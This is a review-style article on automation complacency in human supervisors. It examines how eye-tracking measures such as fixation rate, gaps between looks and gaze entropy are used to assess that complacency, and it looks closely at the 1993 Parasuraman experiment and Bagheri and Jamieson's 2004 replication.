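# Eye-Tracking Measures of Automation Monitoring: What Fixation Rates Show About Complacency

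## Complacency, and why missed failures alone do not prove it

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation warrants. The term is used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and applies to supervisory tasks, in which a person watches automation do a job and steps in when it fails, often while doing other work. Airline pilots do this when the autopilot is flying, as do air traffic controllers when software searches for aircraft on converging paths. Sometimes the automation fails to handle or report an event that it should have, and the person has to catch this automation failure. Investigators and researchers have often attributed misses to complacency.

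Explaining a missed failure as complacency means claiming that the person checked too seldom before the failure. For a long time, researchers had little evidence for this claim besides the miss itself. Eye tracking records where and when a person looks, so researchers can measure the checking separately.

### From incident reports to a definition

The term "complacency" came into this research from aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began collecting reports of hazards and near-accidents in 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, of which 1,407 were relevant to air safety, according to the abstract of *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Staff coded incidents by type of behaviour, and complacency was one of the categories. Later researchers credit Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*,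 with defining it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

This definition combines a mood, a belief and a lapse of attention. An analyst reading a written report could observe none of the three and had to infer them from an account of what went wrong. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, questioned the term early, in a 1981 paper titled *Complacency: Is the term useful for air safety?* More than a decade later, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) still described it as poorly defined in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

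The definition most researchers now work from comes from a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found three features common to most definitions:

- a person is monitoring an automated system;
- the person monitors it less often than some standard requires;
- performance suffers as a result, usually because the person misses an automation failure or reacts to it late.

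The second feature is the most important and the hardest to establish, because it requires both a measured rate of checking and a standard to compare it with. Many studies have left it out. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for instance, define complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction, so any miss in their experiment with 120 non-pilots is complacency by definition. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that researchers have often measured complacency as a missed or unacceptably slow detection. They call it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from an error, because the definition then includes the assumed outcome.

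Some authors would drop the concept of complacency. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, in their 2004 paper *Human factors and folk models*, treated it as a folk concept, a familiar word that sounds like an explanation but doesn't provide one. *Complacency*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, summarizes part of the objection by saying that folk models replace one big term with another instead of breaking it down into smaller ones. A report that attributes a crash to complacency, and then cites the crash as proof that the crew was complacent, adds nothing to the description of the crash.

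The three-part definition answers much of Dekker and Hollnagel's objection. It breaks complacency down into a task, a rate of checking, a standard and a consequence. It also allows a charge of complacency to be proved wrong, because a person who checked as often as the standard required was not complacent, whatever they missed. But this answer works only for studies that measure checking. The objection still mostly applies to studies that only count missed failures.

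### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) counted misses and set the pattern for laboratory work. It used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation that Comstock and Arnegard had written at NASA's Langley Research Center, which shows several tasks in separate windows on one screen. In the tracking task, participants use a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre. In the fuel task, they switch pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level, while flow rates vary and a pump occasionally cuts out for a minute. In the third task, they watch four temperature and pressure gauges for a pointer that strays out of range.

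Participants always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while imperfect automation monitored the gauges. The 1993 article covers two experiments with 40 people in total, each of whom completed four 30-minute sessions. The 1992 report, which gives the mechanics in detail, describes 24 people and a procedure that matches the article's. It appears to be an early account of the first experiment.

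Each pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale. Occasionally, one began to waver around a point away from the middle. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the pointer within four seconds. If the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, so only the pointer showed anything was wrong. The participant then had to press the key for that gauge within ten seconds of the start of the fault, after which the fault corrected itself.

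Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. Automation reliability, the share of faults that the automation handled, differed between groups:

| Condition | Faults handled by the automation, per block | Reliability | Failures left to the participant, per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 | 56.25% | 7 |
| Variable | alternating between 14 and 9 of 16 | alternating | alternating between 2 and 7 |

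Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives the lower figure as 52%, which is most likely a slip. Each block had sixteen faults, and no whole number of them makes 52%, since eight is 50% and nine is 56.25%. The 1992 report states nine, and a later eye-tracking replication also used 56.25%.

Parasuraman and colleagues expected automation with constant reliability, even if it was never very reliable, to make people more complacent than automation whose reliability varied. They drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that this view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. The groups using the two kinds of automation should therefore perform alike at first and differ more over time.

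The detection rate, the share of automation failures that participants noticed in time, did not differ significantly between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups in the first ten-minute block, but differed significantly in each of the remaining eleven. The variable group's rate was above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives the overall averages as 33% for the constant group and 82% for the variable group. The experimenters simulated a breakdown by switching the automation off for the last twenty minutes of the final session. The constant group then improved, but did not reach the variable group's level.

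Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993 that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So the participants could see the faults, but missed them when they had other tasks to do.

In the 1992 report, the researchers also considered rival explanations. Reaction times did not differ, so slower responses do not explain the variable group's greater accuracy. Both groups had monitored the gauges well when they did that task by hand. The number of failures does not explain the difference either. Averaged over blocks, the automation was about 72% reliable for both the constant and variable groups, and both had the same number of failures to catch. Among people with constant automation, those who faced seven failures in every block did not do significantly better than those who faced two.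 That null result deserves some caution, since the whole sample was 24 people and a person with two failures in a block can score only 0, 50 or 100%. Merritt and colleagues also cite a 1993 study by May and colleagues in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand.

The last of these checks bears directly on complacency. Tracking and fuel management were no worse in the variable group than in the constant group, and Parasuraman and colleagues took this to mean that the variable group had not caught more failures by shifting effort away from the manual tasks. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because scores on the manual tasks are a poor substitute for a record of where people looked. If those tasks did not take a participant's full attention, the participant could have glanced at the gauges twice as often and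 tracked just as well.

The instructions complicate matters further. Before the experimental sessions, the experimenters told participants that the gauges would now be automated, so they should focus on tracking and fuel. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and catch whatever it missed. Someone who then looked at the gauges only occasionally was following the first instruction, and the second did not specify how often to look. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that they had the first empirical evidence of the performance consequences of complacency. They had measured the consequences, but their design compared one group with another and had no standard for how often participants should look, so it could not establish that the constant group had looked less than it should have.

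### Rarer failures and later studies

Two failures in ten minutes is still a very high rate for real equipment. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only watched the gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task, waiting for a rare signal on an otherwise dull display. People doing all three tasks were worse at catching the one automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions when the monitoring was under manual control. More people in this group caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The group that only watched the gauges did equally well early and late.

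The third group makes the result harder to interpret, because people doing the simple vigilance task also missed more late in the session, although they had no competing work. Detection can evidently fall with time on watch even when people are not neglecting automation for another task, so a late miss in the three-task group could have either cause. A single-failure design also yields only one hit or miss per person, which is very little evidence of how that person habitually monitored.

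By 2010 the review literature treated the multi-task result as settled. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Merritt and colleagues, following the same review, add that favouring the manual tasks may be a rational strategy, particularly when the automation is highly reliable. If so, the misses in such an experiment result from a sensible division of attention, and it is doubtful that "complacency" is the right name for them.

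Recent experiments still find that people miss automation failures, and the results depend on which kind of automation fails. In a 2025 study of simulated air traffic control, researchers gave 192 participants a tool that highlighted aircraft in conflict, a tool that resolved the conflicts, or both, and made the automation fail once. When only the resolving tool failed, participants with both tools noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those with the resolving tool alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. Among participants with just one tool, the miss rate was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting tool failed than when the resolving tool did. The researchers concluded that participants had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. This interpretation is plausible, but it again infers attention from how often and how quickly people detected failures.

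*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* refines the detection measure by reanalysing a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which people supervised the automated inspection of smartphone screens for scratches while the automation's reliability dropped without warning. The reanalysis estimates how large the drop had to be, within a given period of monitoring, for half of the judgements to be reports of failure, rather than when participants first reported one. This threshold is more informative than a hit or miss, but it still measures what people reported. A high threshold could mean that they seldom inspected the automation's work, or that they inspected it often but were reluctant to report a failure.

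### What a miss leaves open

Each fault in the 1993 task lasted ten seconds. Suppose that a participant looked at the gauges at regular intervals and recognised every displaced pointer visible at the time. That person would have to look about once every 30 seconds to catch 33% of the failures, and about once every 12 seconds to catch 82%. On these assumptions, the constant group checked much less often than the variable group.

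Suppose a second participant looked every five seconds, or twice per fault, but recognised a displaced pointer on only 18% of those looks. The pointers wavered all the time, so one brief glance might well not be enough to tell whether a pointer had shifted. This person would also catch about 33% of faults, the same as the first participant, despite looking six times as often. Only the first participant might be complacent in the sense of monitoring too little. The second has trouble recognising faults, and telling them to check more often would be a poor remedy.

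Inferring complacency from missed failures is no safer when the operator really did look at the automation rarely. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have argued that even an ideal monitor, who divides attention as well as anyone could, will miss some failures. Nor does the absence of missed failures rule out complacency. A person who hardly looks at the automation during a session without failures has none to miss, so a detection rate cannot reveal the neglect.

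Researchers tried to measure supervision itself before they turned to eye trackers. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues planted small irregularities in the automated tasks, such as a slow drift of the tracking target, and asked participants afterwards which ones they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in the gauges and 25% in fuel management. The researchers called this a rough estimate of supervision. It has the same weakness as the detection rate, because participants would fail to report an irregularity if they did not look, looked but did not register it, or had forgotten it by the end of the block.

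Under the 2010 definition, a missed automation failure is evidence for the third feature, that performance suffered. Evidence for the second feature, which concerns how often the person looked, has to come from a record of their looking both while the automation was working and when it failed.

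## From a gaze recording to a monitoring rate

An eye tracker estimates where a person is looking tens or hundreds of times a second. Researchers group these estimates into fixations, the short periods in which the eyes rest on one place, then assign each fixation to a part of the display and count them. Each step involves choices, and some of them can change the resulting rate even if the eye movements are the same.

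### Estimating where the eyes point

Most current trackers film the eye. Nir and Deouell (2026), in *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms*, explain that the software finds the pupil and the reflection of light from the cornea in each video frame. The person first calibrates the tracker by looking at targets in known positions, which lets the software convert positions in the image into a place on the screen.

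The estimate is never perfect. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, define inaccuracy as the angle between the reported gaze direction and the true one. If **g** and **t** are arrows of length one, pointing from the eye to the reported position and to the target, then:

inaccuracy = arccos(**g** · **t**)

They put the error of ordinary video-based trackers at about 0.5°. In one of their own studies with wearable trackers, it ranged from 1.73° to 3.37°. For someone sitting 60 cm from a screen, 0.5° is about half a centimetre, while the wearable trackers' errors would be roughly 2 to 3.5 cm. With an error that large, a look at one gauge could be recorded as a look at the next.

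The error also changes during a session. It grows when the head moves, and in many trackers a change in pupil size produces an apparent shift of gaze even though the eye has not turned. This is a problem for research on complacency because pupils change with workload. *Eye tracking in the cockpit* (Glaholt, 2014), a review of six decades of studies, reports that they widen as mental workload rises. In an experiment that compares light and heavy workloads, the measured gaze could therefore shift in one condition and not the other. The shift would mainly affect fixations near the edge of an area, and researchers can look for it by repeating the accuracy check at the end of the session.

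A tracker's sampling rate determines the shortest eye movement it can capture. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the 1993 complacency experiment with an eye tracker that took 30 samples a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. Fixations last 200 to 400 milliseconds on average, so a typical one yields 6 to 12 samples. A saccade, the rapid jump from one fixation to the next, can fall entirely between two samples. The eye's position still changes from one sample to the next, so 30 samples a second should be enough to count visits to a panel of gauges, but not to measure eye speed well.

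### Separating fixations from saccades

One common method uses dispersion, meaning how widely the samples spread. The software takes a short run of samples and computes:

D = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

If D stays below a threshold for some minimum time, the run is a fixation, and the software extends it until D exceeds the threshold. The threshold is usually 0.5° to 1° and the minimum time 100 to 200 milliseconds, according to *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms*. The other common method assigns samples in which the eye moves faster than a threshold velocity, such as 45° per second, to saccades and the rest to fixations. Adaptive versions compute the velocity threshold from the noise in each recording.

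Researchers cannot simply check which method is right because, as *Noise-robust fixation detection in eye movement data* notes, there is no gold standard for when a fixation starts or stops. In practice, the definition depends on the algorithm. Nir and Deouell ran seven detectors on recordings of people viewing photographs and compared the output with labels from human experts. An adaptive velocity detector matched 98% of the fixation onsets that one expert had marked, whereas two detectors based on dispersion matched 39%. The dispersion threshold was large, at 2.7°, and about a fifth of the saccades were smaller than that. On a second set of recordings, from a different tracker, the same dispersion detectors did better than the detectors with fixed velocity thresholds.

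The settings of a fixation-detection method matter as much as the choice of method. In *Gaze Behavior Effect on Gaze Data Visualization at Different Abstraction Levels*, a viewer watched a box that rested on four targets for three seconds each. As the researchers raised the velocity threshold, the number of fixations changed irregularly, with counts that included 9, 9, 3 and 5. A setting can even reverse a comparison. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* describes work by Shic and colleagues in which average fixations were longer on faces than on coloured blocks when the dispersion threshold was below 3°, but shorter when it was above. Experts recommend a lower threshold than this for adults, so the reversal is more a risk of careless settings than of normal practice.

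For monitoring, the main risk is that the software splits one look into two, which doubles the fixation count although the person checked the gauges once. Counting dwells avoids this because a dwell, in Glaholt's usage, is a group of fixations on the same piece of information, so a split inside the gauge panel doesn't change the number of dwells. Counting fixations or dwells also affects the measured time between looks. If someone visits the gauges every ten seconds and makes two fixations per visit, the mean time between fixations is about five seconds if the researcher includes the short intervals within visits, and about ten if not. Bagheri and Jamieson do not specify whether they included those intervals.

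### Drawing the areas of interest

An area of interest is a region that the researcher draws on the display so that the software can assign fixations to it. Bagheri and Jamieson drew three "lookzones", one for each task in the flight simulation. Areas this large tolerate tracker error well, but they don't show which gauge a person looked at. A look at the first gauge counts as a look at the panel even if the fourth gauge has failed. A person who looks at a four-gauge panel every ten seconds, checking one gauge each time in rotation, looks directly at each gauge only every 40 seconds.

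A separate area for each gauge would show this, but tracker error limits how small the areas can be. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, advise a margin at least as wide as the tracker's inaccuracy. An earlier proposal would require areas at least 3.2° across to capture 80% of fixations, even with a very accurate tracker. Hooge and colleagues consider that too pessimistic because it assumes that people look equally at all parts of an object, when they mostly look near its centre.

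Where two areas touch, a small error can shift a fixation from the gauges to the tracking task, lowering one rate and raising the other. Hooge and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas. If a difference between two groups disappears when the border of the gauge panel moves by half a degree, it is weak evidence that one group monitored less.

### Handling lost data

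Trackers lose the eye when people blink, look away or move out of the camera's range. Niehorster and colleagues give a formula that also catches samples the tracker never delivered:

data loss = 1 − valid samples / (recording time × sampling frequency)

Blinks alone can account for up to about 10% of samples.

Lost data can raise or lower a fixation rate. A brief gap in the middle of a fixation may lead the software to count two fixations, while a longer gap can hide a look. Researchers who divide the count by the whole recording time are assuming that nobody looked at the gauges during the lost time. Dividing by the valid time is better, provided that people behaved in much the same way while the tracker had lost them. Intervals between looks are harder to correct. An interval that contains a gap may be too long, because the person may have looked at the gauges during the gap. But discarding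 all such intervals removes mostly long ones, since a long interval is more likely to contain a gap, and the person then appears to have checked more often.

Much of the gaze data in Bagheri and Jamieson's article seems to be missing. Their 24 participants each completed 12 blocks, making 288 in total, but the correlation between detection and the time between fixations uses only 189. Their test for change in the gaze measure across blocks has 121 error degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent data points left for estimating random variation), while the same test on detection rates has 220. The shortfall is 99 in both cases, so about a third of the blocks seem to have had no usable gaze measure. The article gives no reason, and it reports neither calibration error nor a rule for detecting fixations. The most likely cause is tracking failure. But a block with fewer than two looks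 at the gauges would also have no interval to measure, and leaving out such blocks would hide the worst neglect. The *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, by Dunn, Alexander and colleagues, now provides a checklist for such details.

### Five measures and what they miss

Suppose a person makes n fixations on the gauges during an observation time T. The fixations last d₁, d₂ and so on, and the intervals from the start of one to the start of the next are g₁, g₂ and so on. For the whole display, let pᵢ be the proportion of fixations on area i, and pᵢⱼ the probability that a fixation on area i precedes one on area j.

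| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fixation count | n |
| Fixation rate | n / T |
| Mean time between fixations | (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁) / (n − 1) |
| Dwell share | 100 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / T |
| Gaze transition entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ |

The fixation count depends on how long the session lasted. The fixation rate corrects for that but doesn't show how the looks were spaced. The mean time between fixations doesn't show this either, because it is just the time from the first look to the last divided by the number of intervals between looks. Over a long session, it is approximately the reciprocal of the fixation rate.

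Dwell share, which many papers call percent dwell time, combines the number of looks with their length. A share of 3% in ten minutes is 18 seconds, which could be sixty glances of 0.3 seconds or a single long stare. Mumaw and Billman (2023) point out in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that dwell share also discards when each fixation occurred.

*Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy because dwell share does not capture the order in which people move between tasks. Gaze transition entropy is zero when the current area always determines the next one, and rises as the next area becomes harder to predict. It does not account for time, so a person who alternates strictly between the gauges and the tracking task, with one fixation on each, has an entropy of zero whether they switch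 every second or every minute. Studies also differ in what they count as a transition. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, a study of error detection in a cockpit, counts only moves between different areas, while other studies include successive fixations on the same area.

Entropy also needs a lot of data. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* notes that with many areas of interest, some transitions never occur, which makes the estimate unstable. In *Social wayfinding in virtual reality*, researchers could not compute meaningful values for some participants in phases when their gaze hardly moved. The estimate is therefore poorest for people who rarely look away from the tracking task, the group that a study of complacency most needs to measure.

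### Equal counts, different monitoring

Two operators each make 60 fixations on the gauges in 600 seconds, and a failure stays visible for ten seconds. Operator A looks every ten seconds, so A always looks at least once while a failure is visible. Operator B looks three times, one second apart, and repeats this every 30 seconds, which leaves a 28-second gap between clusters. A failure that starts in the first 18 seconds of a gap ends before B looks again. B therefore misses failures that start in 18 of every 30 seconds, or 60% of possible start times.

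For any pattern of looks, the calculation is to take every gap longer than the time w for which a failure stays visible, subtract w from it, add up the remainders and divide by the total time:

share of failure times with no look = Σ max(0, g − w) / T

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | 60 | 60 |
| Fixation rate | 6 per minute | 6 per minute |
| Mean time between fixations | about 10 s | about 10 s |
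| Dwell share, at 0.3 s per fixation | 3% | 3% |
| Longest gap | 10 s | 28 s |
| Failure times with no look | 0% | 60% |

Gaze transition entropy may not distinguish operators A and B either. If both look back at the tracking task after every glance at the gauges, and make the same total number of fixations on the tracking task, their transition probabilities are the same. All five measures can therefore match even though one operator does not see most failures. To tell A from B, researchers have to report the distribution of gaps, or at least the longest ones.

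B's clustered looks may be useful, since one glance at a wavering pointer may not reveal a fault. The spacing of looks matters most when one glance is enough. If every look reveals the fault, A catches all failures and B catches 40%. If each look has an independent 18% chance of revealing it, A catches 18% and B about 15%.

### Why researchers take logarithms of intervals

Gaps between looks cannot be shorter than zero but have no upper limit. A typical set has many short gaps and a few very long ones. If a person looked at random moments, once every ten seconds on average, half of the gaps would be shorter than seven seconds and one in twenty would be longer than 30. Tests such as analysis of variance, which compares the averages of several groups, work best when the data in each group are roughly symmetrical and equally spread. When data are skewed, as these gaps are, a few long gaps can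 have a large effect on the result.

Taking logarithms shortens the long tail of a distribution. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 5 to 10 seconds is as large as the step from 10 to 20, so the test compares ratios. Bagheri and Jamieson log-transformed their mean time between fixations for this reason.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters. If researchers average the gaps first and then take the logarithm, A and B still get the same result. If they take the logarithm of every gap, average those and convert back, they get the geometric mean, which is 10 seconds for A but about 3 seconds for B (the cube root of 1 × 1 × 28). B would then seem to check the gauges about three times as often as A. The logarithm gives less weight to long gaps, which are the ones in which failures go unseen.

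### Reading a gauge from the corner of the eye

A fixation count records where the eyes pointed, but it cannot show what the person took in. People sometimes fail to notice what they look at directly, and they can see things they never fixate. If a person can read a gauge from the corner of the eye while watching the tracking target, the count for the gauge may be zero even though the person is checking it continuously. A better tracker would not fix this, because the eyes do not move to the gauge.

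How often pilots take in information without looking directly at a display depends on the display. People see fine detail only in the central few degrees of vision, so Glaholt concludes that pilots must fixate instruments precisely to read them. Peripheral vision is good at detecting motion, though, and Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can pick up how fast an airspeed or altitude display is changing without looking at it. They add that a pilot who notices such a change will often turn to look. The tracker then records only the look, although the pilot had already noticed the change.

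Clutter makes peripheral reading harder, an effect vision scientists call crowding. According to Hooge and colleagues, an object is harder to identify when its neighbours resemble it, when they are close to it, and when the whole group is further from the point of gaze. The four gauges in the 1993 task were alike and their pointers all moved, so participants probably could not read a displaced pointer well while watching the tracking target. A warning light would be much easier to see peripherally, but the one in that task stayed green when the automation failed.

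Enlarging the area of interest does not solve the problem. If the area covered every point from which a person could read the gauge, it might extend into the tracking window, and the software could no longer distinguish tracking from monitoring.

Researchers need a separate test to measure how much people see from the corner of the eye, because a normal gaze recording doesn't show it. In the simplest method that Hooge and colleagues describe, an observer's eyes follow a pen tip as it moves away from an object, and the observer says when they can no longer identify the object. A stricter method, which Glaholt describes, hides everything outside a small window that follows the person's gaze. If people then catch fewer failures than with the full display, they had been using information from outside that window.

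## The Bagheri and Jamieson experiments: long gaps between looks that later shortened

In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, repeated the 1993 complacency experiment with an eye tracker. The original researchers had only watched participants' eyes informally on video and saw no systematic difference in scanning between the constant and variable groups, though they did not rule out a small one. Bagheri and Jamieson measured a large difference, but they argued against calling the people who looked least often complacent, mainly because of how those people's scanning changed over two hours.

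### The replication

Bagheri and Jamieson recruited 24 people who had never used the flight simulation. After ten minutes of training, each participant completed four 30-minute sessions, divided into twelve ten-minute blocks in total. As in 1993, each block had sixteen gauge faults, and participants had ten seconds to correct any that the automation missed. They knew that the automation would sometimes fail, but nobody told them when they had missed a failure.

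The participants were split into four groups of six. The automation handled 87.5% of faults in every block for the constant-high group and 56.25% for the constant-low group. Two variable groups alternated between these levels, one starting high and the other low. Over the whole experiment, each person had 24 failures to catch in the constant-high group, 84 in the constant-low group, and 54 in the variable groups.

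The main gaze measure was the mean time between fixations on the gauge panel. At the end of each session, participants also used ten-point scales to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing each task themselves.

### Fewer failures caught and longer gaps

In the replication, the constant-high group detected a smaller share of failures than any other group, and the constant-low group did about as well as the variable groups. This partly differs from the 1993 result, in which the two constant groups did about equally badly.

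Bagheri and Jamieson tested whether a low detection rate simply reflected how rare the failures were, since people tend to miss more signals when signals are rare. They compared the constant-high group with whichever variable group had highly reliable automation in the same block, so both had two failures to catch. The variable groups still did significantly better. At the low reliability level, the constant group did worse than the variable groups in 11 of 12 blocks, but the difference was not significant. Tracking and fuel management did not differ significantly between the four groups.

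The groups differed more in their gaze data than in their detection data. The constant-high group went longer between looks at the gauges than any other group, and the other three did not differ reliably from one another. As a rough estimate from the published test statistics, group membership accounts for 84% of the variation between people in the logarithm of the gap between looks, and 64% of the variation in detection. With four groups and 24 people, these shares are 3F / (3F + 20), where F is the analysis-of-variance ratio, 34.60 for the logarithm of the gap and 11.92 for detection. Samples this small tend to inflate such estimates, but the difference between groups in the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

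Bagheri and Jamieson matched the groups on reliability when they compared detection, but they report the gaps between looks only across all blocks. The variable groups faced an average of 4.5 failures per block, while the constant-high group faced two. It makes sense to look less often when there are fewer failures to catch, so some of the difference in gaps might be appropriate.

Longer gaps between looks went with fewer detections (r = −0.57). Bagheri and Jamieson calculated this correlation from 189 blocks, but the blocks came from only 24 people, and several blocks from one person are not independent evidence. The 95% confidence interval would be −0.66 to −0.47 if all 189 blocks were independent, and −0.79 to −0.22 if each person counted only once. The relationship probably exists, but its strength is much less certain than it would be with 189 independent blocks.

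Pooling the groups is also a problem because the constant-high group had both the longest gaps and the poorest detection. That alone would produce a negative correlation across the whole sample, and could do so even if people who looked more often caught no more failures than others in their group. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would have shown whether looking more often helped.

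### The argument from the time course

The constant-high group's average gap between looks grew during the first three blocks, then shrank towards the other groups' level from the fourth block. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency. They reasoned that if long experience of dependable automation made people complacent, the neglect should have appeared late and lasted. Instead, the group began to check more often while the automation was as reliable as before. They added that this change did not appear in the detection rates, so researchers without an eye tracker would have missed it.

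The gaps between looks shrank after half an hour, which counts against Parasuraman and colleagues' prediction that people's view of constant-reliability automation becomes more fixed with repetition. Gaps that kept growing would have fit that prediction.

It is less certain that the constant-high group's gaps lengthened and then shortened. The interaction between group and block, which tests whether the differences between groups changed over time, was not significant, so the experiment did not show that this group changed differently from the others. The gap did vary significantly across blocks when all four groups were taken together, but that does not show that it rose and fell in one group while staying level in the others. The rise and fall was read from a graph of data from six people at most.

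About a third of the blocks seem to have had no usable gaze measure, so each group's figure for a block probably comes from just under four people on average. A mean over so few people can change because different people are included in it. For example, if three participants have average gaps of 10 seconds and a fourth has an average gap of 50 seconds, their mean is 20 seconds. If the tracker then loses the fourth person, the mean drops to 10 seconds, although nobody has changed how often they look.

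If the gaps did shorten, a return to caution is one of several possible reasons. The turning point came at the fourth block, the first of the second session. Participants had just stopped work and answered questions about how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in monitoring the gauges, which could have prompted them to check more. Practice could also have played a part. Participants had only ten minutes of training, so tracking and fuel management may have taken up most of their attention in the first session and less of it later, leaving more time for the gauges.

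Detection rates were also too coarse to confirm the change. The six people in the constant-high group had a combined total of 12 failures to catch in each block, so one more catch raised the group's rate by 8 percentage points. If their true rate were 40%, chance alone would typically move a block's result by about 14 points. A real improvement in detection could easily go unnoticed, or the shorter gaps may not have helped much.

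Even if the constant-high group's recovery were well established, the group could still have been complacent earlier. If it checked too seldom in the first half hour and missed failures as a result, it was complacent then. The time course is relevant to how complacency develops, but it does not establish whether the group checked too little at any point.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review cites the replication as evidence on complacency, although Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that interpretation. Both sides accept that the constant-high group looked less often and caught fewer failures. Bagheri and Jamieson compared groups with one another and had no standard for how often anyone should have looked. They acknowledged at the end of their article that more general conclusions would require a comparison with an optimal sampling rate.

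### Trust and self-confidence

Bagheri and Jamieson's second argument was that poor monitoring might not reflect excessive trust. If participants neglected the gauges because they trusted the automation too much, the constant-high group should have reported more trust than the others. But trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups or from one session to the next.

This null result is weak evidence. The researchers reported a statistical power of 0.3, so the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. By the same conversion as before, group membership accounted for about 15% of the variation in trust, which could be an important difference in a larger study. The ratings also began too late to show whether trust had grown with the gaps. Participants first rated their trust after the third block, when the constant-high group's gaps were at their longest.

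People who trusted the automation more tended to have longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and lower detection rates (−0.39). These correlations pool repeated measurements from the same people. With only 24 independent observations, neither would reach the usual threshold for significance, about 0.40 for a sample of that size.

Bagheri and Jamieson described trust as having a moderate-to-large effect on monitoring and detection, but monitoring and detection could have affected trust instead. Participants did not find out about the failures they missed, so someone in the constant-high group who caught neither of the two failures in a block might reasonably have thought that the automation had worked perfectly. People who seldom looked could therefore have trusted the automation more because they had seen fewer of its failures.

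The constant-high group reported the least confidence of the four groups in its ability to monitor the gauges, although the overall difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that these participants knew the automation was imperfect, saw few failures and suspected that they were missing some. That suspicion could explain why they began to look more often, and it also fits poorly with the older definition of complacency as self-satisfaction.

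### Telling people when the automation is weak

Bagheri and Jamieson presented a second experiment in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, at an engineering conference in The Hague in October 2004. They studied what happens when participants learn that the automation's reliability depends on the circumstances. Later authors cite the experiment for the finding that complacency is more likely when people get no explanation of how the automation behaves.

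An explanation of this kind could improve detection without increasing the total number of looks. Suppose automation misses one fault in ten minutes in clear weather and seven in ten minutes in cloud. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to favour either condition and may look at the gauges 30 times in each. Someone who knows it can look 15 times in clear weather and 45 times in cloud. Both people look 60 times in 20 minutes, so their overall fixation rates are the same, but the second looks mostly when failures are common. Researchers would have to calculate fixation rates separately for each condition to see the difference.

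Telling participants about the automation's weak points also changes how to interpret a long gap between looks. Participants who get no explanation must estimate the automation's reliability from the failures they happen to catch. If they look too rarely, they may be ill-informed rather than careless, and better information would help them more than a warning to stay alert.

### Later experiments on reliability and gaze

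The closest later experiment used an updated version of the same flight simulation, with more people and more levels of reliability. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, divided 65 students into five groups of 13. One group monitored the gauges unaided. The other four had a red alarm light above the gauges, which came on for between 68.75% and 93.75% of faults, depending on the group. The alarm only signaled a fault, so the participant still had to find the faulty gauge and reset it. Everyone worked for three ten-minute blocks and was told to treat the three tasks as equally important.

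The eye tracker recorded how much of participants' viewing time went to each task. The two groups with the most reliable alarms spent a small share of it looking at the gauges, and the group with the 75% alarm spent somewhat more. All three groups' shares stayed stable across the three blocks. In the group with the least reliable alarm and the group with no alarm, the share rose from block to block, with most of the added time taken from the tracking task. Unlike Bagheri and Jamieson, Onnasch and colleagues found a significant interaction between group and block, meaning that the groups changed differently over time.

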